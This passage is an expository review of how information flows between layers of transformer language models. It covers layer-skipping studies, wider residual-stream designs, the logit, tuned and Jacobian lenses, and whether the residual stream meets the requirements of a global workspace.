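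In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what later layers computed much more than skipping one in the second half did, but both affected the output probabilities about equally. The late layers seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of each other, using content that is already in the stream by the middle of the network. If so, many layers read the same content, which is closer to a broadcast than the inhibition signal in GPT-2 was, although these layers all contribute to the same prediction.

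In a second version, the researchers skipped a layer only at tokens up to some position and measured the effect on later tokens, which can receive the change only through attention. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. The information that attention moves between tokens therefore comes mostly from the first half.

Skipping layer 3 also changes layers 4 to 59, so these experiments cannot show whether layer 60 reads layer 3's output directly or responds to changes in the layers between them. To isolate direct effects, Csordás and colleagues also subtracted one layer's output from the input of a single later layer, without passing the change on. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) uses the same test. In Llama 3.1 70B, scattered pairs of layers showed strong direct effects, and the paired layers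 were not always close together. Some layers in a large model therefore respond directly to much earlier ones. However, the score is a maximum, so a single token can produce a strong pair, and the test doesn't show how common such direct reads are in ordinary text.

Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers, is the clearest case of delayed reading. Its early layers hardly build on the contents of earlier tokens' residual streams. They seem to accumulate content until around layer 40, where the model begins to combine information across tokens. A single layer then moves most of the features from many previous layers at once. The other models Csordás and colleagues tested did not behave this way.

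They also replaced one token's vector after a given layer with an average vector that carried no information about the prompt. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, this changed the answer's probabilities when done at layers up to about the middle of the network, but had little effect at later layers. By then, attention had probably copied the information needed for the answer into later tokens' streams. Late layers may still use that information, but they read it from the stream at the answer's position rather than from the token where it started.

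### Does a deeper model reach further back?

Csordás and colleagues tested whether harder problems require longer chains of layers, using mathematics problems of varying difficulty and questions that combine varying numbers of facts. For each prompt, they averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its effect on later tokens. The average did not rise with difficulty.

They also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Each layer of the small model best predicted the layer at the same relative depth in the large one. The larger model therefore seems to spread much the same computation over more layers. A message that crosses 10 layers in the small model may have to cross about 17 in the large one, even though the computation has no more steps. This comparison used only one pair of models.

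Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. They wanted to find the depth at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. Their first measure is where a layer's output stops pointing against the stream on average and begins to reinforce it. The other two decode a prediction from each layer. One records where its divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the other where its five most likely tokens begin to overlap substantially with the final five. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned models reached these points at the following fractions of their depth:

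| Model | Layers | Reinforcement begins | Divergence halves | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The first fraction hardly changes with size, which supports the idea that larger models spread the same computation over more layers. But the measures disagree about where refinement begins, so the common summary that models waste half their layers is too simple. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one small reasoning model, the divergence measure placed the transition at the second of 28 layers. Neither training models to reason at length nor giving them harder tasks noticeably moved the transition.

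Csordás and colleagues cite work in which Gromov and colleagues deleted half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, although performance on mathematics fell. Late layers could still change the output probabilities without changing the most likely answer. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that, among models of equal width, layers in the deeper ones had less effect and were more redundant.

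Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, measured how rarely later layers affect each other. In a standard 32-layer model with about 400 million parameters, only about 1% of layer pairs (roughly three of nearly 300) had a score C above 0.45. The count excludes every pair in which the skipped layer was in the first quarter of the network, because the first few layers are important in almost all architectures and would have dominated the result. The 1% is therefore little evidence about whether late layers depend on the earliest ones. They clearly do, but the strong effect of skipping one of the first layers includes everything that the layers in between do with its output.

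### Long links in circuit tracing

Circuit tracing follows individual features instead of whole layers. The 2025 version uses a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute for the model's MLP layers. Each transcoder feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and every later one. For a single prompt, researchers then graph how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the prediction.

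An early feature can have a direct link to a late one in such a graph even if the model relays the content through the layers in between. Suppose the MLPs in layers 5 to 15 each read the same content and write it again. A single transcoder feature in layer 5 can stand in for all of these writes, so the graph shows one direct link instead of a chain. The features also don't reconstruct the MLP outputs perfectly. The remainder enters the graph as error terms, which researchers can't trace back to earlier features.

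These graphs are therefore better evidence that late computation depends on early content than that the content travelled unchanged. Csordás and colleagues make a related point about the circuits that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced in 2025, including one for addition. The circuits necessarily span several layers, but they typically combine simple operations into a single, more complex one. Csordás and colleagues knew of no complex mechanism that a model sometimes uses to produce its output and sometimes uses to supply input to another complex mechanism.

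### Widening the stream

If late layers use content that is all in the stream at once, the stream must be wide enough to hold it. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this width could be an important bottleneck. This is hard to test in a standard transformer because widening the stream also enlarges every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. In a model shaped like GPT-2 medium, doubling the width doubles the parameters and increases the computation by about 94%.

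In *Residual Matrix Transformers*, Mak and Flanigan (2025) avoid most of the extra parameters and computation by replacing each token's vector with a matrix. To write a list of numbers, a component multiplies the list by a learned key and adds the result to the matrix. If it writes (5, 1) with the key (0.6, 0.8), it adds the rows (3, 0.6) and (4, 0.8). If another component then writes (10, 2) with the key (0.8, −0.6), the rows become (11, 2.2) and (−2, −0.4). A component that reads with the first key adds 0.6 times the first row to 0.8 times the second and gets (5, 1) back. Longer keys make the matrix larger, but the lists stay the same length, so the components' main weights don't have to grow. Doubling the stream adds less than 1% to the model's parameters and computation.

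Their largest model had a stream four times as wide as a 405-million-parameter transformer's. It reached the transformer's final loss with 25% fewer parameters, 41% fewer training tokens and 58% less computation. Reaching that loss still took 4% longer because each training step was slower.

Part of the reduction in computation comes from replacing the attention heads' large matrices with short keys, not from widening the stream. Two comparisons isolate the effect of width. With equally wide streams, a small matrix model and a transformer of the same shape had almost the same loss, 3.42 and 3.43. When Mak and Flanigan varied only the stream's width, from 384 to 4,096 numbers, the loss fell with each increase. The widest model needed 25% fewer tokens and 23% less computation to match the final loss of a 768-number model.

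This is better evidence that space is scarce than any of the erasure experiments. But a wider stream could help neighbouring layers as much as distant ones. Easier training could also be the cause, because the new reading and writing operations mostly keep the variance of signals and gradients steadier at the start of training. The equal loss at equal width suggests that easier training is not enough on its own, but it doesn't fully rule out that possibility, since the variance also depends on the length of the keys.

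Hyper-connections widen the stream differently, by keeping several parallel copies of it, often four. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the copies and writes its output back to all of them with learned weights. Another learned matrix mixes the copies between layers. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, tested which of these parts matter. The full design lowered the loss by 0.027, and learned mixing alone lowered it by 0.022.

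When only the mixing is learned, every layer reads the plain average of the copies and writes equally to all of them. If the copies start identical, mixing can then change only the weight of each earlier layer's output in what a later layer reads. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from reweighting earlier outputs, which a standard stream cannot do because it adds every output with a weight of 1.

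Repeated mixing can also amplify signals too much. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the mixing matrices together amplified signals by a factor of up to about 3,000, and the loss suddenly jumped during training. Xie and colleagues prevent this by requiring the entries of each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. Their version adds 6.7% to training time, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adopts it.

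### Fetching earlier outputs directly

The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI went further in *Attention Residuals* (2026) by dropping the running sum. The input to layer l is instead

x(l) = Σ a(i,l) · v(i)

where v(0) is the embedding and each other v(i) is the output of an earlier attention or MLP layer. The weights are positive and sum to one. They depend on how well each normalised output matches a vector that layer l has learned, so they vary with the text. A late layer can give an early output half of the total weight, however many layers have written since.

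Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory in large models, so a lighter version adds up the outputs within each block of layers and gives later layers a weighted combination of the block totals. In the Kimi Team's experiments, this version matched the loss of standard models trained with 1.25 times as much computation. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes its use in Kimi K3, whose 93 layers form eight blocks, so that each layer draws on at most nine sources. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) also uses the block version. In these models the stream is not a plain sum of earlier layers' outputs, so the virtual weights between two layers in different blocks must be multiplied by a factor that changes with the text.

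The learned weights indicate which earlier layers a model uses when it isn't limited to the most recent ones. According to Flecto's *Attention Residuals* (2026), a summary of the Kimi Team's work, layers attend most strongly to their immediate predecessor, but the embedding keeps a noticeable weight at every depth. *Attention Residuals (AttnRes)* (2026), a blog post on the same work, adds that deeper layers sometimes attend to very early ones. Layers therefore read mostly from nearby layers even when distant ones are just as accessible, and the exceptions are often the embedding or very early layers.

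### Poor delivery or easier training

A standard layer can select content from earlier layers by direction, as the heads in GPT-2 do, but it cannot change the weight of one earlier layer's whole output. The Kimi Team therefore overstate the limit when they argue that a standard layer has no selective access to earlier outputs because it receives them as one compressed state. They also report that their design keeps the layers' outputs at similar sizes and spreads gradients, the signals that guide training, more evenly over the layers. Better predictions could come from either change.

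The comparison by Wang, Huang and colleagues helps to separate them. They trained ten designs with about 400 million parameters each on the same data, chose the best learning rate for each design, and made the models deeper and narrower while keeping their total size roughly constant. These are the losses for three of the designs:

| Design | 16 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard stream | 2.759 | 2.782 |
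| Attention residuals, full version | 2.751 | 2.718 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |

The advantage of attention residuals over the standard stream grows from 0.008 to 0.064 as the number of layers doubles. This would be expected if the standard stream delivers content less well over longer distances, but training problems can also get worse with depth. In 1.6-billion-parameter models, attention residuals still benefited from depth, but hyper-connections no longer clearly did.

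Four of the other designs change how the model normalises or scales its vectors, which should help if the main problem is that the residual stream's vectors grow in length. None of these designs benefited consistently from extra depth, so this growth is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

How a model combines the outputs of earlier layers matters at least as much as whether it has access to them. One design in the comparison, MoDA, lets attention heads read keys and values from earlier layers, but it did not benefit consistently from depth. Flecto reports a similar result for DenseFormer, an older design that combines earlier outputs with fixed learned weights. DenseFormer's loss was 1.767, against 1.766 for a standard model. Attention residuals reached 1.737, or 1.749 when their weights could not vary with the text.

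Late layers also depended more on earlier ones in the new designs. About 16% of pairs scored above 0.45 with attention residuals and 7% with hyper-connections, compared with 1% in the standard model. As before, these figures exclude the first quarter of the network. The scores may not be fully comparable, because with attention residuals each layer's state is a new mixture instead of the previous state plus one output.

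An architecture can reach a lower loss without passing on early layers' work more effectively at every depth. At 32 layers, the block version of attention residuals had a loss of 2.730, against 2.782 for the standard model. Yet it gave almost no weight to new outputs until it had stored its first block, so its first eight layers effectively received little besides the embedding as input. The lower loss also doesn't show that the standard model is missing content it needs, because a model trained with a plain sum can learn to relay early content through its middle layers.

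## Decoding intermediate states: the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

If a standard model relays early content through its middle layers, researchers may be able to detect it there by decoding the residual stream at each layer. They do this with a lens, which maps an intermediate vector to a ranking of vocabulary tokens. The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all end with the model's own unembedding but differ in what they do to the vector first.

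### The logit lens

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), only normalises the vector:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here h is the stream's vector after some layer, norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding. A logit is a token's score before the softmax. The model's final vector is h plus everything the remaining layers add, so the lens gives the prediction the model would make if those layers added nothing. Using the lens to interpret h assumes that a direction that raises the score of "red" at the final layer also stands for "red" in earlier layers.

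Neither assumption has to hold, but in GPT-2 the results made sense. In the 48-layer version, the lowest layers sometimes gave nonsense, slightly higher layers gave words of the right type, and later layers gave better guesses. After "GPT-3, an", for instance, the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". By the middle of the network, the model's final prediction was usually among the leading candidates.

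nostalgebraist gives two reasons why this works. Each layer adds to its input, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to leave existing content where it is. Weight decay also favours many small changes over a few large ones. But a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still make exactly the same predictions, and then the lens would show only noise.

### The input that seems to vanish

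Before the first layer, the stream contains only the token's embedding. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the lens returns roughly the input token there. After a single layer, the decoded distribution already looked more like the final prediction, 47 layers later, than like the input. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from resembling the input to resembling the output. The result suggested that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once.

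A test with a rare word did not fit this. The text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it, stopping just before the last word, and the model correctly predicted "plasma". The lens ranked the word near the top only in the last layers. But the model could copy the word, so something in the streams must have identified it all along.

A later addition to the post reports how highly each layer ranked the input token at that token's own position. Many input tokens kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of a vocabulary of 50,257, which is well above the middle but too low to appear in a top-ten list. The first "plasma" was particularly well preserved. The sudden jump was also partly an effect of the measure, KL divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. The jump was much smaller when measured from the input instead of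 the output.

The input token disappears from the lens partly because of the task. When the same matrix embeds and unembeds tokens, leaving a token in its original direction amounts to predicting that the same token comes next, which is usually wrong. The OPT neurons that lower the score of the token activating them would suppress this prediction and so remove the input from the lens. An induction head could still copy the token, because it reads the stream through its own matrices, which can use different directions from the unembedding. Later layers can therefore use content that the lens does not show.

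### Where the logit lens breaks down

The method works less well on many other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even in an extended version that keeps the model's last layer and skips only the ones before it.

In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. The opposite happened in GPT-2, so whether the input token vanishes depends on the model, specifically on how its intermediate vectors line up with its unembedding.

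The lens is also biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probability for each vocabulary item over many positions and compared these averages with those of the model's final probabilities. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits. If the lens always gives some words too much probability until the last layers, the later drop in those probabilities is not evidence of how the model responded to the text.

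### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. The layers that the logit lens skips may add something far from zero on average, and the model may use different directions for the same content at different depths. Their tuned lens corrects for both:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(A · h + b))

The lens has a separate matrix A and constant vector b for each layer. A converts the layer's directions into those the unembedding uses, and b approximates what the remaining layers usually add. Training adjusts A and b, but not the model, to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. The method assumes that a fixed linear map plus a constant can do this well enough at each layer.

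In Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the tuned lens predicted the text better than the logit lens at every depth and was much less biased. But better predictions do not always mean that a lens has recovered more information from the stream. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the tuned lens's learned matrix, A, barely changed anything in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. Without the learned bias, b, the tuned lens gave nearly the same readouts as the logit lens. Its advantage at those depths came from b, which is the same for every text.

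### Why drift does not stop later layers from reading

The change in directions with depth is called representational drift. Belrose and colleagues measured it in Pythia 12B by comparing the layers' covariance matrices, which record how the entries of the stream vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices were. Part of the difference came from two entries with extreme values that first appear at layer 4, but the drift remained after the researchers removed them.

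The drift is gradual, since a tuned lens trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest rise in error. The error rose more where the layers' covariance matrices differed more, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and error.

Drift is compatible with a shared channel because each layer has its own input weights, so a late layer can read an early layer's format. Suppose layer 3 writes 5 along (1, 0) to record that a noun is plural, and from layer 10 onwards the model records plurals along (0, 1). If nothing cancels the first write, it is still there at layer 20, where a neuron with the read direction (1, 0) gets 5, whatever direction the layers around it use. The logit lens would not show the write if the unembedding read plurals only along (0, 1).

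Drift is therefore mainly a problem for a decoder that uses one fixed matrix at all depths. But it also makes sharing harder, because if several layers write the same content in different directions, a later component needs weights for each direction it reads. A common format would remove that need.

### Causal tests of the tuned lens

A lens could reach the right prediction by using features that the model ignores. To check whether the tuned lens does this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the stream that most influence the lens, each perpendicular to the ones before it. They removed these directions from the model one at a time, by setting the stream's value along each direction to its average over a large set of text.

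At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to most affect the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

A second test compared the kind of change as well as its size. In Pythia 160M, the researchers took the ten most influential directions at each layer, replaced the stream's values along them with values from another text, and measured whether the lens's prediction and the model's output changed in the same way. Agreement was higher in later layers, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

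These tests show that the model's output depends on what the tuned lens decodes, but not that any later layer reads it. Removing a direction at layer 18 also changes the vector that reaches the unembedding, so the output could change even if no later attention head or neuron read that direction.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, tries to include what later layers do. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. If raising entry 3 of an intermediate vector by 0.01 raises entry 7 of the final vector by 0.02, the corresponding slope is 2. Gurnee and colleagues calculate these slopes for the vector at token t and the final vectors at t and every later token t′, then average them:

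J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over t, all t′ ≥ t, and many texts

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

Each layer has its own matrix J, averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, although in the researchers' tests as few as ten sequences were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other two. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

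The method assumes that the effects of small changes can be scaled up to a whole vector, and that the average over many texts is informative about the text at hand. The averaging is meant to identify what a vector generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later, and to leave out effects specific to one context.

Counting later tokens matters because models often retrieve information before the token where they use it. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", where it is very unlikely to be the next word, so a lens that looks only for the next word would probably miss it. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens, so Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's measured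 advantage to future tokens.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, applies both lenses to Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model from Google, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

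### Slopes and correlations

The tuned lens learns which final predictions correlate with which intermediate vectors, while the J-lens measures how a small change to an intermediate vector would affect the model's output. Nanda argues that this is why the two lenses behave differently, and a simplified version of the spider example shows how.

Let x be the strength of "spider" in the stream, with x = 1 in texts about spiders and x = 0 elsewhere. A later neuron adds 1 to the score of "eight" only if x is above 0.5. The neuron therefore makes the score 1 higher in texts about spiders, and a linear regression across these texts finds a slope of 1. A lens fitted in this way shows "eight" once the stream contains "spider", even before the neuron has run. A change in x from 1 to 1.01, or from 0 to 0.01, doesn't cross the threshold, so the Jacobian's slope for "eight" is 0. Its slope for "spider"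 can still be large, because that content stays in the stream and may lead the model to say the word.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) show in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that this difference disappears if intermediate vectors follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, because the average Jacobian then equals the slope of the best linear regression on the same target. In the example, a normally distributed x would sometimes lie close to 0.5, where a tiny change switches the neuron on, and these cases would raise the average slope to the regression's value. Nanda's explanation therefore holds only if values cluster away from the thresholds or the theorem's conditions fail in some other way. They fail in every transformer with attention, because the final vectors also depend on other tokens' streams. A regression can pick up content from those streams that is correlated with x, while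 the Jacobian holds the streams fixed.

The theorem also helps explain why the J-lens's readouts are mostly noise in the lowest layers. A linear map cannot reproduce the nonlinear part of what the later layers do, and the average Jacobian is not the best linear map if the vectors are far from Gaussian. Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink in Qwen3-8B as the starting layer gets closer to the end of the network. Noisy readouts in the first third of a network therefore don't show that the early layers have written nothing useful.

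### The three lenses compared

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on prompts that require a known intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. On a question with the answer "red" and the intermediate "Mars", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave fragments such as "vah" below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% depth onwards.

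For a systematic test, they used six sets of prompts, including arithmetic, rhyming poetry and questions in several languages. They scored each lens by how highly it ranked the intermediate concept at its best layer. The J-lens came first on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing on the poetry and word-association prompts. The next token in those prompts was a line break or a full stop, so a lens that predicts the next token had little to recover.

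The order reverses for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens does this best at every depth because it is trained to do so. The J-lens does worst, trailing even the logit lens through most of the network. The tuned lens is therefore the best choice for predicting the model's output, while the J-lens is better for showing what the model has computed so far.

Each lens assigns every word a direction in the stream, and the researchers also compared the causal effects of removing these directions. On questions that take several steps, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. The two older lenses' directions still affected the output, so Barez and colleagues' conclusion that these lenses are largely useless for interventions is slightly overstated.

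All three lenses agree in the last few layers, because little computation remains and each one shows the next token. In roughly the first third of the layers, no two of them agree. Their differences are most useful in the middle layers, though Gurnee and colleagues write that even there the logit lens captures much of the same content as their own method.

### How often the lenses miss things

In a review requested by Anthropic, Nanda reproduced the J-lens paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from another company. Nanda still expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and falsely detect others, partly because concepts and tokens do not match one to one. For example, many models split numbers into single digits, so "twenty-two" has no token of its own even if the model represents it as one concept.

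Longer words cause the same problem. In a transcript about blackmail, the J-lens showed only the fragments "black" and "ext". Gurnee and colleagues built a variant that decodes "blackmail". They made it by averaging vectors from passages in which a chosen word is about to appear. Like the tuned lens, this variant learns from correlations and sometimes decodes the final answer instead of an intermediate step.

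*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the logit lens missed many answers but gave very few false alarms. It compared the lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal vector into a separate prompt and has the model put its content into words. The test covered 8,864 reasoning steps from three models. At middle layers, the two methods agreed on whether the vector contained the expected answer in 75.6% of steps. In the other 24.4%, only Patchscopes detected it. The paper concludes that the logit lens is conservative. But Patchscopes runs more of the model's layers on the vector, so it may sometimes work out an answer the vector did not yet contain.

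Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for cases where adding a vector to the stream makes a model perform a task although the logit lens cannot find the answer. The added vector was the average difference between prompts with and without worked examples. Nadaf found ten such cases among 72 combinations of task and model. In the most striking case, Llama-3.1-8B named a country's capital 88% of the time with a vector added at layer 4. In ordinary runs, the capital was among the lens's top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time at any layer.

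This gap is less surprising given that the logit lens did best at layer 32, the last layer, where its output is the model's own prediction. So the unmodified model was not about to say the capital either. Even in runs with the added vector, the capital showed up in the lens's output in at most 7.8% of cases. A likely reason is that the model could give the answer anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens covered only the first.

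Nadaf's trained probes are better evidence of hidden content. A small neural network trained as a probe recovered the answer from the unmodified stream in five of the ten cases. In a version of Gemma-2-9B, the probe ranked the first letter of a word among its top ten tokens 91% of the time, compared with 8% for the logit lens. An identical probe trained on shuffled answers did so 35% of the time, so guessing common letters explains only part of the result.

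Nadaf describes this content as nonlinearly encoded but did not test a full linear map. The study's version of the tuned lens could only rescale and shift each entry of the stream, so it could not undo a rotation, which is one of the main purposes of the matrix A in the original tuned lens. This restricted lens closed only one of 14 gaps, but that does not show that a full tuned lens would have failed too.

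Yan and colleagues found that most of the total strength of the slopes the J-lens averages comes from a small share of the pairs of starting and later tokens. Some of these pairs link a token to itself or a near neighbour, and others involve a few special tokens that affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones. Fitting the lens on only the strongest 10 to 20% of positions made it better at recovering intermediate concepts, so the standard average apparently mixes a useful signal with a lot of noise.

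### Refining a prediction and passing messages

Work with lenses has encouraged a view called iterative inference, which seems to compete with the view of the stream as a communication channel. It holds that the stream contains a draft prediction, which each layer improves a little. nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 mostly works this way, immediately turning inputs into guesses and then refining each guess in light of the others.

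*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes a version of this called "Guess-then-Refine", in which early layers promote common words and later layers replace them with words that fit the context. Function words such as "the" settle early, while facts and content words take longer. The early guesses may come partly from the lens, because a tuned lens whose output depends mostly on its constant b, as in the lower layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, would show common words there whatever the model was computing.

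Belrose and colleagues tested the idea without relying on decoded words. For each layer, they found the direction of change in the vector that would lower the loss fastest if the model stopped there and made its prediction. In Pythia 6.9B, every layer's output pointed at least slightly in that direction in at least 95% of cases. Removing any single layer except the first also raised the loss very little, which suggests that most layers make small adjustments.

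But the alignment was weak. The cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, so at most 0.25% of the squared length of a layer's output lay along the direction of fastest improvement. Chance would have given far less, since the vectors compared had more than eight million entries, but nearly all of a layer's output could still serve some other purpose.

One such purpose is to send a message to a later layer, which can happen alongside refinement. Suppose the unembedding reads a word's score along (1, 0), and a neuron in layer 20 reads along (0, 1). Layer 5 writes (1, 4), so the logit lens shows a score of 1 and misses the 4 in the second coordinate. The neuron in layer 20 reads that 4 and writes (3, 0), which raises the score to 4. The logit lens shows only that the score rises from 1 to 4, but the rise depends on the message layer 5 sent to layer 20.

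Induction works in much this way. The previous-token head's record at "kettle" does little to predict what follows "kettle", so a lens at that position may not detect it. The induction head reads the record later, from another token, and the prediction there suddenly improves. Message passing is how successive layers get the information they need to refine the part of the stream that the unembedding reads.

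### From a decoded word to a reader

A lens, like a probe, is not part of the model. If the logit lens shows "Mars" halfway up the network, the vector there lines up with the unembedding's direction for "Mars". If the tuned lens shows "Mars", vectors like that one tend to come before a prediction of "Mars".

The J-lens goes further because its slopes include the effects of later layers. But the slopes are averages over other texts, and they include the direct route from the stream to the unembedding, which bypasses later layers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses J-lens readouts on versions of Olmo 3 and warns that the readouts are not evidence that the model uses the decoded information. A readout also does not identify which layer wrote the content. A word that first becomes readable at layer 21 may have been in the stream since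 layer 6 in a form the lens could not decode.

Changing the content gives stronger evidence, especially when the decoded word is an intermediate step and not the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the stream's values along two J-lens directions, one for the model's intermediate concept and one for an alternative. They then counted how often the top prediction became the answer matching the alternative. This happened substantially more often with J-lens directions than with logit-lens or tuned-lens directions in all three sizes of Claude they tested.

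The direct route to the unembedding is a poor explanation for such a switch, because it would raise the score of the alternative concept's own name, not of the answer that follows from it. Nanda considers that it might also raise the answer's score if the directions for "France" and "Paris" share a general Frenchness, so that inserting "France" also inserts some of "Paris". But in the middle layers, exchanging the intermediate concepts worked significantly better than exchanging the answers themselves, which this overlap would not predict. Some later component therefore probably reads the intermediate concept and computes the answer from it. The exchange does not identify that component or show whether more than one reads the concept.

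## What a global workspace requires beyond a shared channel

Swapping an intermediate concept points to at least one later reader, but a global workspace needs far more than that. To get from a shared channel to a workspace, one has to establish six premises:

1. The components read from and write to one shared medium.
2. What they write persists long enough for others to use it.
3. Many specialised processes read it.
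4. Its capacity is limited, so it cannot hold everything the processes produce.
5. Contents compete for entry.
6. Whatever enters is broadcast to all the processes, including those that handle the input.

The experiments on attention heads, erasure and lenses mostly concern access and persistence. They provide much less evidence about capacity, competition and broadcast, which distinguish a workspace from an ordinary channel.

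### Where the requirements come from

Baars's original 1988 theory already contains most of this list, including the competition. Processes compete because the common space is too small for everything they produce.

Dehaene and colleagues turned the theory into a claim about neurons. When a representation becomes strong enough, a widely connected network of neurons suddenly begins to encode it, and loops of activity between brain areas sustain it. They call this change ignition. It is all or nothing, so a representation is either broadcast or not. In vision experiments, the widespread activity appears about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus.

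To apply such theories to AI, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 co-authors compiled a checklist of indicators in a 2023 report. Simon and Long (2023), in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*, summarise its method. The more indicators a system has, the more confident one can be that it is conscious, assuming that consciousness depends on computation and that current theories are roughly right. Four of the indicators come from global workspace theory:

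| Indicator | Requirement |
|---|---|
| GWT-1 | Several specialised systems (modules) that can work in parallel |
| GWT-2 | A workspace with limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck and requires a way to select what enters |
| GWT-3 | Global broadcast, so that every module can use what is in the workspace |
| GWT-4 | Attention that depends on the system's current state, so that the workspace can query one module after another during a complex task |

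GWT-3's "every module" includes the modules that process the input. A network with several input modules, a narrow bottleneck and several output modules would still fail if nothing flowed back from the bottleneck to the input modules. A follow-up paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), also uses indicators to adjust confidence that a system is conscious.

Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026), in *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, use a similar list of six markers. They separate the claim that a system has a workspace from the claim that a workspace makes it conscious. The six premises concern only the first claim, and the second depends on much more than the architecture. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, built a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with degrees of belief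 in different theories. For current language models, it gave probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions they entered.

### One stream or many

Each token position has its own residual stream, so most of the components active in a forward pass cannot directly read any given stream. Tait and colleagues instead treat all the streams together as the candidate workspace. This medium is more widely shared, because attention heads connect the positions, but it is also much larger. In GPT-2 small, one stream has 768 dimensions, while the streams for a 500-token text have 384,000 in total. Including more of the model to satisfy the first premise therefore makes the fourth harder to satisfy.

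Tait and colleagues rate persistence as "absent" in bare language models, with high confidence, because the stream doesn't carry anything beyond the current episode. This seems too strict. Their definition also includes contents that stay available over several processing steps, and a write to the stream can last through many layers. While a model generates text, its attention heads can also still read the streams at earlier tokens. But the stream doesn't protect messages. Any later component can write over one, and no mechanism determines whether it should.

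For the third premise, there is good evidence that components specialise, since induction heads and name movers do quite different jobs. There is less evidence that many different components use the same content. In GPT-2 small, the components known to read the inhibition signal all do the same job. The late layers of Llama 3.1 70B seem to share content, but they all use it to adjust the same prediction.

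### Which parts are the modules?

Butlin, Long and their co-authors conclude that the residual stream is not a global workspace. Their main argument, as Simon and Long summarize it, is a dilemma about what counts as a module.

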